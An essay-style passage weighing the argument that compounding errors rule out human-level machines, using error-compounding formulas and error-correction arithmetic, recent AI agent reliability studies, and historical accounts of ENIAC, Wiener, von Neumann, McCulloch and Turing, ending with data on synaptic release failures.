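# Whether reliability limits rule out human-level artificial systems

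## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

The reliability argument holds that machines cannot become as capable as people because errors or instability grow with complexity, until a machine complex enough to match a human fails too often to function. The argument dates from the 1940s, when the first electronic computers ran on thousands of valves and the mathematicians Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, and von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, described most of the difficulties it rests on. Later critics raised versions of it against defence software, quantum computers and, in the 2020s, language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text.

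Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine that performs at human level needs a very large number of parts and very long chains of operations.
2. Every part sometimes fails, and every operation sometimes goes wrong.
3. Errors pile up as parts and operations multiply, because nothing removes them as fast as they arise.
4. Once enough errors have piled up, a machine stops doing useful work.
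5. A machine of human-level complexity would reach that point before it finished the kind of work people do.
6. Therefore no machine can perform at human level.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about 3 and 5. Premise 3 is a claim about design. It holds for a machine that cannot catch its own errors, but it may be false for one that can. Premise 5 is a claim about quantities, so judging it requires some idea of how often the parts fail, how long the chains are and how much failure is acceptable in the work.

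### Three versions

The most common version of the argument is that errors accumulate. Parts fail at random and each operation uses the results of earlier ones, so a long enough chain of operations will almost certainly contain a wrong result. The usual remedies are better parts and redundancy, which means adding extra parts, copies or symbols so that the system still works when some of them fail.

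A machine can also fail when every part works. In a large connected system, a small disturbance may return to its starting point larger than it began, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Suppose a disturbance travels round a loop and shrinks by a tenth on each circuit. After 100 circuits, about one part in 38,000 remains. If it grows by a tenth on each circuit, it reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size. Engineers call this growth dynamic instability. It depends on how strongly the parts act on one another, so making each part more reliable does not prevent it.

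Overload, like instability, can bring down a system whose parts all work. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random, the average time a job spends in the system is the average service time multiplied by 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. That is twice the service time at half load, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A system close to its capacity can therefore seem to work well until traffic rises slightly.

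The remaining version of the argument is that, past a certain complexity, nobody could understand the machine well enough to design or mend it. A technician who knows that one of a million parts is faulty, and who can test half the machine at a time, can find the fault in about 20 tests, because each test halves the number of suspect parts and 2 to the 20th power is just over a million. This method fails if two faults mask each other, and a million parts form about 500 billion pairs. Such complexity would limit engineers, but a system that nobody understands may still work, as a brain does even though nobody can repair it part by part.

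### Independent errors

Only the accumulation version comes with a standard formula. Take a task of n steps and let e be the per-step error rate, the probability that any one step goes wrong. Assume that errors strike independently and that a single error spoils the result. Every step must then go right, and the probability of that is

success = (1 − e)^n

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, success comes to 0.99^100, or about 37%. To find the point of even odds, set (1 − e)^n equal to one half and take logarithms, which gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e). For small e the denominator is very close to e itself, so even odds require

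e ≈ 0.69/n

If each step has a 1% error rate, the chance of completing a task without error falls below 50% at 69 steps. A task ten times as long needs a tenth of the error rate per step to have the same chance of success. The table gives the chance of a faultless run for several combinations of error rate and task length.

| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
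|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90.5% |

The same formula works for hardware, with n as the number of elementary operations and e as the component error rate, the probability that one valve, gate or neuron gives a wrong output in one operation. The formula is valid only when n and e refer to the same level. A computer may perform billions of gate operations during one step of a task, and the per-step error rate already includes the effects of any gate errors. Multiplying an error rate measured on steps of reasoning by a count of transistors therefore gives a meaningless number.

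The formula is too pessimistic for the many tasks that tolerate some mistakes. Its assumption of independence can also make the estimated success rate too low or too high. Suppose half of all runs take place in good conditions, with no errors, and half in bad conditions, with a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs have no errors, compared with 37% under independence. If the error rate instead rises steadily from 1% at the start of a run to 3% at the end, someone who measured only the early steps would predict 37%, when the true figure is about 13%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents (language models that act in many steps with tools), treats independent compounding as a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed as a law, which seems right in general.

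### Adding correction

Premise 3 is where the formula needs changing. Suppose some procedure catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step uses the result. The errors that survive then occur at a rate of e(1 − c), and

success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

If a machine makes an error on a fraction e of steps, and a fraction c of those errors is caught, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 0.69/(e(1 − c)) steps without an uncaught error. With e at 1%, catching 90% of errors raises that length from 69 steps to about 690, and catching 99% raises it to about 6,900. Going from 98% to 99% detection doubles the length of task the machine can manage, because it halves the share of errors missed.

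*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of no more than about one in 1.4 million steps. At a 1% error rate, the chance of an error-free run has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Correction can raise that chance to 50%, but only if it misses no more than about one error in 14,000.

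No single check needs to be that good. If each check catches 90% of the errors that reach it, and the checks miss different errors, then k checks in a row let through only one error in 10^k. If each step has a 1% error rate before checking, a million-step task has a 37% chance of finishing without an uncaught error with four checks per step, 90% with five and 99% with six. Running several copies of a step and taking the majority answer can have a similar effect.

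The quality of correction depends heavily on how the checks differ, so their number alone can mislead. If all the checks miss the same errors for the same reason, a common-cause failure, the extra checks add nothing to the first. Suppose one error in a thousand is invisible to every check. The surviving error rate can then never fall below one in 100,000 steps, however many checks the designer adds, and a million-step run succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts.

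The corrected formula also treats repair as immediate, but it often takes longer. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of mistakes by AI agents, recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that allows for delay. A run is either clean, contaminated by an unrepaired error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a chance r of recovering. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if r is zero, compared with about six in ten if r is 25%.

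These parameters are made up and describe no real system, but they allow a comparison with the simpler formula. A contaminated run with a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of failure at each step will recover before it fails in 25 cases out of 30. That makes c equal to 5/6 and the effective error rate 0.5%, so the simpler formula gives 0.995^100, or about 0.61. The two calculations agree closely, so for rough purposes c can be treated as the chance that a run is repaired in time.

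### Four possible conclusions

"It cannot work" may mean that a human-level machine is impossible in principle, with any parts and any budget. The formulas don't support this claim. For any finite number of steps n and any target P short of certainty, a positive effective error rate of about −ln(P)/n is low enough. Proving impossibility would require a reason in physics or logic why e(1 − c) can never fall below some fixed floor, and also evidence that human-level work involves chains too long for that floor.

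A more modest claim is that such a machine is impossible with present parts. This can be true when someone makes the claim and stop being true a few years later, because both e and c change with technology.

The machine may instead be possible but expensive. If each check costs as much as the step it examines, five checks make every step six times as expensive, and whether anyone will pay that is an economic question. But the cost per step can grow much more slowly than the length of the task. On the same assumptions as before (a 1% error rate, and independent checks that each catch 90% of errors), a better-than-even chance of success requires five checks per step for a task of a million steps and eleven for a trillion, so a task a million times as long costs only twice as much per step.

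Finally, the machine may be able to do the work but not dependably enough for anyone to rely on it safely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An average success rate does not show these differences. Suppose two machines each complete three tasks out of four. One always fails on the same quarter of the tasks, so its users can learn to give those tasks to somebody else, while the other fails at random, so its users have to check everything. Showing that a machine would be undependable may provide a very good reason not to put it in charge of a power station, but it leaves open whether the machine can exist.

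### What "human-level" means

A human-level machine performs about as well as people across the tasks people do, and is about as fallible. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar standard for artificial general intelligence, which must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Testers would then calculate the percentage of people the machine outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A machine that scored above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each, but it could still make many mistakes, because the people in the sample make them too.

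People's error rates are easy to underestimate. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts them at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions such as writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people building spreadsheets made errors in 3.9% of cells. At that rate, the formula gives a chain of 100 dependent cells about a 2% chance of having no errors. People checking spreadsheets catch about 60% of errors on average. With e at 3.9% and c at 0.6, the chance that the chain has no errors rises to about 21%. Close inspections of 85 working spreadsheets similarly found errors in 94% of them.

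People would fail a standard of perfection, so the reliability argument holds only if a machine of the required complexity would do worse than the people whose work it is meant to match, after allowing for whatever correction each of them uses. Some jobs require more reliability than any person can offer, and a machine may well be unfit for them. That would show that the machine had failed to surpass people, but it could still equal them.

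*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and no agreed set of tasks exists. This is a serious objection to a mathematical theory of intelligence, but less serious for somebody who wants to know whether a machine can do a bookkeeper's job, because the machine can be compared with bookkeepers. A proponent of the reliability argument is in a harder position, because premise 5 places human-level complexity beyond a breaking point, and nobody can establish that without at least a rough idea of where human level lies.

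## Valve computers and the first statements of the limit, 1943 to 1949

### ENIAC

A valve, which Americans call a vacuum tube, is a glass tube in which a small voltage switches a stream of electrons on or off. Radio owners knew that valves burn out. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work*, engineers reasoned that a device with more valves would break down sooner, so nobody tried to build one that depended on hundreds of them. Britain was an exception, because Tommy Flowers built the codebreaking machine Colossus there in 1943 with about 1,600 valves. But Colossus was secret, so few engineers could learn from it.

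ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, was the public test of valve reliability. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built it at the University of Pennsylvania and unveiled it in February 1946. AMEDD's *Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer*, a US Army course, states that ENIAC's 17,468 valves, working at 100,000 pulses a second, had 1.7 billion chances to fail every second.

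The worry was reasonable, because if valves last 1,000 hours on average and 18,000 of them run at once, one fails about every three minutes. In *From ENIAC to Everyone*, a 1989 interview, Eckert told Randall that ENIAC lost a valve about every two days and that the engineers could find it within 15 minutes. He said it was a myth that somebody had to run about with a box of valves, changing one every few minutes. The Computer History Museum gives a similar rate, one valve every day or two, and adds that the maintenance team took time to become that quick at finding failures.

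One failure in two days among 18,000 valves works out at about 99 years of combined service per failure, although no single valve ran that long. The rate was low because valves mostly fail when they are new or old, and Eckert used neither kind. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* describes how he chose valves that had already run long enough to show they were reliable but still had many useful hours left. Eckert, who called the result "a very radical idea in a very conservative fashion", also ran the circuits at about a quarter of the valves' normal voltage, which kept them cool, and divided the machine into plug-in units that staff could swap in seconds.

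He was remembering his own machine after more than forty years, so the figure may overstate its reliability. It also covers only dead valves, not those that gave one wrong pulse and then recovered. Still, a machine that stops for 15 minutes every two days loses only about 0.5% of its time.

Eckert's methods made failures rarer and repairs faster, but ENIAC still had to stop when a valve failed. Stopping for repairs was workable with 18,000 valves, but it would not be in a machine with as many valves as a brain has neurons, which scientists of the 1940s put at about ten billion (later counts are nearer 86 billion). If ten billion valves were as reliable as ENIAC's, about three would fail every second, and if each took 15 minutes to find and replace, nearly 3,000 would be out of action at any moment. A machine on that scale would have to keep working with broken parts.

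### Wiener on malfunction and overload

Wiener took up the problem in "Cybernetics and Psychopathology", chapter VII of his book. He wanted to know how the brain avoids gross blunders when individual components malfunction, and he began with computers because their operators faced the same difficulty. A machine that takes a tenth of a millisecond per operation performs 864 million operations in a day. Electronic parts had turned out far more reliable than anyone had hoped, but the chance of at least one error over that many operations was still considerable.

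People who calculate by hand check each step and trace any error back to where it began. Wiener thought this impractical for a fast machine, because a slower check would hold the machine back and storing every intermediate result would make the equipment intolerably large. He thought it better to give every operation to two or three separate mechanisms at once, which he described as the method in general use. With two, the machine stops when the answers differ and an operator looks for the fault. With three, it accepts the majority answer, carries on, and signals where the third disagreed. A well-designed machine would also assign no part permanently to any stage. It would use the first free part of the right kind, as an automatic telephone exchange finds a free line, so that staff could replace a defective part without much delay.

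Wiener described how errors accumulate and offered a remedy, and he supposed that the brain used a similar one. He doubted that any important message depended on a single neuron. He quoted Lewis Carroll's line "What I tell you three times is true" and suggested that a message reaching one level of the nervous system could leave it by any of several routes.

Wiener was less confident about faults that involve no broken part. In a network with many neurons, he argued, activity that travels round a loop can hardly stay stable for long. Either it dies away, as a passing memory does, or it draws in more and more neurons until too few remain for ordinary thought. He took this to be what happens in the obsessive worry of an anxiety neurosis. Computers had a milder form of the problem, in which a machine could enter a cycle that nobody seemed able to stop. Operators cleared its memory and started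 again with different data. If that failed, they shook the machine or gave it a large electrical pulse, and as a last resort they disconnected the part responsible. A brain is harder to reset. Sleep clears some of the activity, and Wiener saw electric shock treatment and lobotomy as violent versions of the operators' methods.

These loops are a form of dynamic instability, which a majority vote does not correct. Wiener did not calculate how large a network must be before such loops become likely. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby began working on that question in the following years.

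Wiener's best-known calculation concerns overload. He noted that many structures have a maximum size. A land animal can grow so heavy that its legs give way, and above a certain height a skyscraper's lifts take up too much of the lower floors. A telephone exchange built to a fixed plan also has a limit, beyond which too many calls fail. Wiener guessed that subscribers would be satisfied if 99% of calls got through, could do business at 90%, would be annoyed at 75%, and would start to give up their telephones at 50%.

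Suppose a call passes through n stages of switching, each equally likely to fail and independent of the others. To get a share p of calls through,

success needed at each stage = p^(1/n)

Wiener's calculation uses the formula for independent errors from the previous section to find how reliable each stage must be. If a call passes through five stages, each must succeed about 95% of the time (94.4% is closer) for 75% of calls to get through. Each stage must succeed 98% of the time for 90% of calls to get through, and 87% of the time for half of them to. He concluded that a system with many stages shows no obvious sign of trouble until traffic reaches a critical point, and then "goes completely to pieces".

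The formula alone does not support that conclusion. Half of all calls get through when the failure rate per stage is 12.9% with five stages, or 1.4% with fifty. Doubling that rate cuts the share of successful calls from 50% to 22% with five stages and to 25% with fifty. A long chain drops to 50% success at a much lower failure rate per stage, but its success rate does not fall more sharply when that failure rate doubles.

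Calls start failing suddenly because the failure rate rises much faster than the traffic. By the standard formula for lost calls, a group of 100 lines turns away about 1% of calls when demand would keep 84 lines busy on average, and about 10% when it would keep 104 busy. An increase in traffic of less than a quarter therefore makes failures ten times as common at each stage, and the share of calls that get through five such stages drops from 95% to 59%. The error rate depends on the load, so it is not a fixed property of the parts.

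He then applied the idea to people. Human behaviour probably depends on longer chains of neurons than that of any other animal, so he expected human brains to work close to overload. Too much traffic, or the loss of some channels to injury or circulating worries, could overload a brain. He expected the faculties that use the longest chains to suffer first, and he believed people value these most.

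Wiener argued that size made the problem worse. He compared two brains of the same shape, made of cells and fibres of the same thickness, with one brain twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger has eight times as many cells, because their number grows with volume, but only four times as many long-distance fibres, because their number grows with the area of a cross-section. If the cells are equally active, each long fibre has to carry twice the traffic. He concluded that the human brain was "probably too large already" to use everything in it efficiently. He wondered whether its size might lead to extinction, as he supposed the great horns of the titanotheres (extinct mammals that looked like rhinoceroses) had done.

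The evidence for this was thin. One of his examples was stuttering in left-handed children whose parents had made them use the right hand. He attributed it to a traffic jam between the two halves of the brain, but called this only a possible explanation. The geometric argument is sound, but it applies only to brains built to a constant plan. A designer who can increase the number of long-distance connections faster than volume grows does not face the same limit.

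Even if Wiener was right about the brain, his limit does not support the reliability argument. He placed it at about the size of the human brain, which works, so a machine that reached the same limit at the same point would already be at human level.

### Ten thousand valves and ten billion neurons

At the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann compared computers with the nervous system. The largest computers then running had about 20,000 switching parts, and he expected the next few to have between 2,000 and 6,000 because their designers had found a better way to build the memory. He used 10^4 as the order of magnitude for a computer's switching parts and 10^10 for the neurons of the central nervous system, so the nervous system had about a million times as many.

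Von Neumann estimated that valves were somewhat over a thousand times faster than neurons, but each took up about a billion times the space and used about a billion times the energy. ENIAC weighed 30 tons, drew 150 kilowatts and could hold 20 ten-digit numbers, or about 700 binary digits.

Early in 1949, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch told American electrical engineers at their winter meeting in New York that ENIAC had no more relays than a flatworm. A valve computer with as many relays as a human brain, he said, would not fit into a large building, and it would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. If anything, he understated the power needed, because at ENIAC's consumption per valve, ten billion valves would draw about 75 million kilowatts, far more than Niagara could supply. McCulloch put the brain's consumption at 2.4 watts by one estimate, and von Neumann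 later used 25 watts.

These comparisons rightly made a brain-sized valve computer look absurd, but they covered only bulk and power. They did not show whether errors would have stopped such a machine if somebody had built it. McCulloch thought engineers could not hope to compete with nature until manufacturing had advanced enough for them to print the electrodes of a valve on plastic, separated by films one molecule thick.

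Von Neumann thought poor materials explained both why computers were so large and why their parts were not wholly reliable. A valve controls its current across a gap of about a millimetre, whereas a neuron does so across a membrane about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume. Engineers could not just shrink the gap, because two pieces of metal very close together may touch when something vibrates, and may weld together if they are at different voltages. A damaged nerve membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself after a short delay.

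### How much error a machine could stand

Von Neumann estimated that a television performed tens of millions of operations, and a radar set possibly billions, before producing a usable result. Each operation in those devices contributes only a little to the result, so a single mistake usually does little damage. In a computer, however, each step uses the results of earlier ones. He estimated that a calculation worth giving to a fast machine involved at least a million multiplications of about a thousand elementary steps each, or a billion steps in all. In perhaps 30% of them, a single error could ruin the entire result.

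A typical problem might need as many as 10^12 operations, so the error rate had to be well below 10^-12 per operation. Telephone engineers considered a relay acceptable if it failed once in 10^8 operations and excellent if it failed once in 10^9. Von Neumann called the reliability that computers required "higher, but not prohibitively higher" than these standards, though he warned that the margin was unlikely to be wide.

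Von Neumann returned to the subject in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He asked how reliable each part would have to be if a single failure anywhere were fatal. For a computer, he assumed 5,000 valves, each acting 100,000 times a second, and required seven hours between failures. For a person, he assumed 10^10 neurons, each firing ten times a second for 60 years. The table shows the number of operations for each and how many errors there would be if every part were as reliable as an excellent telephone relay.

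| Case | Operations | Error rate needed per operation | Errors at 1 in 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical computing problem | 10^12 | well below 10^-12 | 1,000 |
| Computer running for seven hours | 10^13 | about 10^-13 | 10,000 |
| Human nervous system over 60 years | 2 × 10^20 | about 0.5 × 10^-20 | 200 billion |

Von Neumann thought that valves did not reach 10^-13 and that neurons probably did not either, let alone the far stricter figure that a lifetime would require. McCulloch agreed that nerve cells were less reliable than the best relays, and added that nobody can replace them. Yet people live for 60 years, so von Neumann concluded that a single failure is not fatal to the nervous system. He told his audience that if a living organism had to catch, explain and correct every error, it "would not run for a millisecond". His figure was roughly right, since ten billion neurons firing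 ten times a second, each as reliable as an acceptable relay, would produce an error about once every millisecond.

Von Neumann suggested that organisms keep working despite errors. In his account, the system detects whether an error matters and ignores it if it does not. Otherwise, the system blocks off the faulty region, works around it, and repairs it later or abandons it for good. The organism fails only when it has lost so many regions that the rest can no longer cope. In the Hixon lecture he had already contrasted this with the practice of computer engineers, which he called "overcaution, generated by ignorance". He said that organisms make errors as inconspicuous and harmless as possible, whereas engineers designed computers to make errors as conspicuous as possible, so that the machine would stop and somebody could mend it before a second fault made the first harder to find.

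His description of the organism was partly a guess, since nobody knew how a nervous system would sense that an error mattered. But he had concrete examples of redundancy, such as a nerve that signals pressure by sending pulses at a rate that rises with the pressure. Expressing a number near a million by counting takes about a million pulses, while binary notation needs only 20 digits. Counting is wasteful, but one missed pulse changes the number by only one, whereas one wrong digit in a 20-digit binary number can change it by more than 500,000.

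McCulloch found another example in the eye, where about 100 million light receptors feed about a million cells that send signals on to the brain. If one of these cells fires only when 100 receptors signal together, he argued, the probability of a signal arising by chance may be one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. This figure is the best case for redundancy because it assumes that the receptors err independently. McCulloch mentioned in the same lecture that a person who presses on an eye sees a light that is not there. The pressure excites many receptors at once, which is a common-cause failure, so one in 10^30 is a poor estimate of how often the eye produces false signals.

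Redundancy also hides faults. Nerve cells die and nobody notices until a pathologist looks at the brain under a microscope. The redundancy helps the patient but makes it harder for a doctor to locate a problem. McCulloch thought ENIAC was hard to troubleshoot for the same reason, since it did many things in parallel and could go on producing answers after some of its parts had failed.

Von Neumann suspected that reliability also requires energy. In the Illinois lectures, he estimated that the physical minimum for a single yes-or-no decision near body temperature is about 3 × 10^-14 ergs. A neuron uses about 3 × 10^-3 ergs, 100 billion times as much, and a valve used 200,000 times as much as a neuron. He did not know why neurons use so much more than the minimum, but guessed that it had to do with reliable operation. If he was right, the brain works partly because it uses far more energy than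 the physical minimum.

### An exchange in Pasadena

The discussion after the Hixon lecture came close to the reliability argument. The biologist Paul Weiss pointed out that nervous systems cope with countless injuries and alterations, including many that experimenters invent. He questioned whether anyone could imagine a mechanism whose designer had foreseen all of these and built in a correction for each.

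Von Neumann's first answer was a calculation. A machine that makes one error in 10^10 operations will make about 100 errors in a problem of 10^12 operations, so it is useless for that problem. Von Neumann proposed connecting three such machines and having them compare results after every operation. If two agree and the third differs, all three continue with the majority's value. If all three differ, they stop. The system goes wrong only when two machines err on the same operation. The probability of that is 10^-10 × 10^-10, or 10^-20, for each of the three possible pairs, which gives 3 × 10^-20 per operation. Over the entire problem, the probability is 3 × 10^-8, or about one in 33 million.

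Voting after every operation corrects a single machine's error before later operations use the wrong value. If the machines worked separately and compared only their final answers, each would already have made about 100 errors, and probably none of the answers would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that the three machines fail independently and that the equipment comparing them never fails. Von Neumann knew that the second assumption was a problem. If a second machine checks the first, he said, nothing checks the second, and adding a third to check it leaves the third unchecked. Two machines also have more parts than one, so together they make more errors. He claimed only to have made error much less likely, and he did not deal properly with unreliable voting equipment until 1952.

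Weiss objected that the nervous system could remedy situations nobody could have foreseen, which went beyond correcting known types of error. Von Neumann disagreed, arguing that a designer has to foresee errors only by general type and can ignore the details. An engineer can build a machine that works as long as no electrical resistor in it drifts by more than 10% from its design value. The machine will then survive any disturbance that keeps the resistors within that range, however ingenious or unexpected. Armour plate similarly stops every projectile below a certain force, including ones designed after the plate was made.

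This is a good reply to the claim that a designer must list every possible accident. It is weaker as an account of the brain, because both examples resist damage only up to a threshold, and Weiss was also talking about nervous systems that keep working after someone alters their pathways. McCulloch then asked whether computers could replace their own damaged parts after an air raid. Von Neumann had no doubt that engineers could design machines to repair themselves under suitable conditions. He blamed the practical difficulty on the materials of the time, which he expected to improve, and did not think that "any question of principle" was involved.

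### The missing theory

Von Neumann did name one obstacle that better materials would not remove, the lack of an adequate theory of complicated machines. Formal logic covers whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, but not how many steps it takes, even if they would outlast the universe. It also treats every step as certain. A theory of real machines would have to count the steps and allow each a small probability of failure. He expected it to resemble thermodynamics, the physics of heat and disorder, more than existing logic.

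He said in Pasadena that without such a theory, engineers were unlikely to build machines much more complex than the ones they had, and a machine as complex as the human nervous system was "inconceivable". This was a claim about what people could design in 1948, and he went on to sketch the theory he wanted. It belongs with the worry about machines too complex to understand, although out of context it sounds like the reliability argument.

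In the Illinois lectures, he similarly called it "quite possible" that engineers were close to the limits of what they could build without fundamental new insights. He added that one should be careful with such statements, because they could sound ridiculous five years later.

Von Neumann also had a reason to doubt that complexity only makes things worse. In the Hixon lecture, he argued that machines above some minimum level of complexity could reproduce themselves or even build more complicated machines, and he outlined a design for one that could copy itself. The common assumption that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, he said, holds only below that level. His design assumed parts that worked, so it does not show that errors become easier to control as machines grow. But his argument is hard to reconcile with the view that he thought complexity must end in breakdown.

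He saw a possible drawback in the flexible design he admired. If the parts of a system are independent enough to reorganise themselves and take control in an emergency, they may also start to work against one another. He thought that something like this happened in the human nervous system, and that the computers of 1949 were too rigid to have the problem.

### Who held the strong form?

Neither Wiener nor von Neumann concluded that a machine of human-level complexity could not work. Wiener proposed a limit on the size of brains, which he set at about the size human brains already have. Von Neumann attributed his limit to the materials and theory available to engineers at the time. McCulloch emphasised the gap between machines and brains more than either of them, but in the same lecture he explained how unreliable nerve cells produce reliable behaviour.

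Some of their contemporaries did believe that machines could never recover from disturbance as organisms do, and Bates (2014) discusses several of them in *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe*. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in a 1947 lecture that a machine serves a purpose somebody else has given it, and that each of its parts has a fixed function. But an organism can improvise, so if a young child loses half of its brain to a stroke, the other half can take over language. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a related claim in 1958, as did the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy in a 1968 book, where he wrote that a mechanised organism could not regulate itself after a disturbance.

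This is the nearest thing to a strong form in the early literature, but it is a different argument, because Canguilhem objects to the kind of thing a machine is. His objection would apply equally to a machine with ten parts or ten billion. It does not depend on errors growing with complexity, and better parts would not answer it. A machine that reorganises itself after damage would count against it, and Ashby was already working on one in the 1940s. As Bates recounts, Ashby reasoned that a machine that breaks becomes, in effect, a different machine. He concluded that a designer could arrange for a machine to break whenever its current organisation failed to keep it stable, and to go on breaking until it reached one that did.

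Later writers have sometimes made von Neumann's doubts sound more final than they were. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, argues that von Neumann found grave limitations in a mechanical model of the brain, and that the alternative he proposed was a serious blow to cybernetics. That may be a fair account of the effect on cybernetics as a movement, but it isn't evidence that von Neumann thought brain-scale machines impossible, given what he told McCulloch about self-repair.

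The claim that failing parts ruled out a machine on the scale of the brain looks largely like a later reconstruction, though other writers between 1945 and 1960 may have made it. Its elements all appear in the lectures of 1948 and 1949: long chains of operations, tiny tolerable error rates and the word "inconceivable". But these amount to an impossibility only if one leaves out the scheme in which three machines vote, and assumes that the materials and theory of 1948 would never improve.

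## Turing's reply and the evidence from fallible human brains, from 1947

The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1947 that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. He was then designing a British computer, the ACE (Automatic Computing Engine), and described it in a talk to the London Mathematical Society. Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, was answering an objection from logic. Logicians had proved that, for some formal systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one. A machine that must never be wrong will therefore sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician, according to the objection, would look for new methods and eventually decide. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a better-known argument of this kind, based on Gödel's theorem, in 1961.)

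Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designer could let it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and is always right, but they set no limit on how much intelligence a fallible machine can display.

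In a 1948 report, Turing gave an example of a mistake caused by intelligence. The young Gauss, asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, is supposed to have seen that the numbers were evenly spaced and written down 483 at once. Suppose the teacher then sets 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, but changes the ninth number from 111 to 112. A child who uses the shortcut gets 1,887, while a less intelligent child who adds the numbers one at a time is more likely to get the correct answer, 1,888.

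### Two kinds of error

Turing returned to the subject in 1950, when he discussed the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of the reliability argument. He thought the complaint confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designer did not intend. An error of conclusion happens when the machine's output means something false. For example, a machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes reach a false conclusion even if every part works.

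Better parts therefore prevent only some errors. Suppose a machine gets 1% of its steps wrong, and faulty parts cause one in a hundred of those errors. Perfect parts would reduce the error rate only to 0.99%. Voting among identical machines would not correct the remaining errors, which are common-cause failures that all the machines would share. A part can also fail without making the conclusion false, as when two working machines outvote a faulty third.

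Turing's reply removes the demand for perfection, but it does not show that a machine can tolerate every error rate. False conclusions compound over a long task just as faulty pulses do. He also acknowledged leaving breakdowns out of most of his discussion of intelligence.

Turing dealt with errors of functioning when he described the ACE's memory, which was to store digits as pulses of sound in five-foot tubes of mercury. Each pulse would reach the far end in about a millisecond, and a circuit would read it and send it through again. With a simple amplifier, he thought, the tube and the amplifier would have to be extremely good for a signal to survive even ten trips, because each trip would add more distortion.

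Turing's circuit would restore the signal instead of just amplifying it. Suppose random heat motion can shift a signal by at most d on each trip. Each digit has a range of acceptable signals, and the ranges are far enough apart that a shift of d cannot make one digit look like another. If the circuit brings every shifted signal back into its proper range, the digit survives any number of trips. Real noise has no maximum, so a large disturbance will occasionally change a digit, but small errors no longer add up. The circuit is therefore an exception to premise 3 of the reliability argument, which assumes that nothing removes errors as fast as they arise.

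He also wanted programmers to make the ACE frequently test equations that should hold if nothing had gone wrong. If a test failed, the machine would stop and display which one.

### Synapses, noise and cell loss

Turing had little evidence about how often the brain's parts fail. Neuroscientists can now observe these failures at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical. When an electrical impulse arrives, the synapse often releases nothing.

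Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, measured how often individual synapses release the chemical glutamate in slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They gave neurons a protein that lights up on contact with glutamate, then triggered single impulses and watched 27 terminals, the swellings on a nerve fibre that release it. The terminals released glutamate on 26% of impulses when the surrounding fluid contained 1 millimolar of calcium, and on 87% at 4 millimolar. Neighbouring terminals on the same fibre failed independently, so the failures probably arose at each terminal and not because the impulse died out on the way.

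In *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells*, Holderith and Nusser (2026) used a newer version of the protein on 1,263 terminals in slices of mouse hippocampus. Only about 20% released detectable glutamate on the first impulse, and about 30% stayed silent through a train of nine. More calcium and a drug that prepares the terminals for release made silent synapses work, so they were not simply broken.

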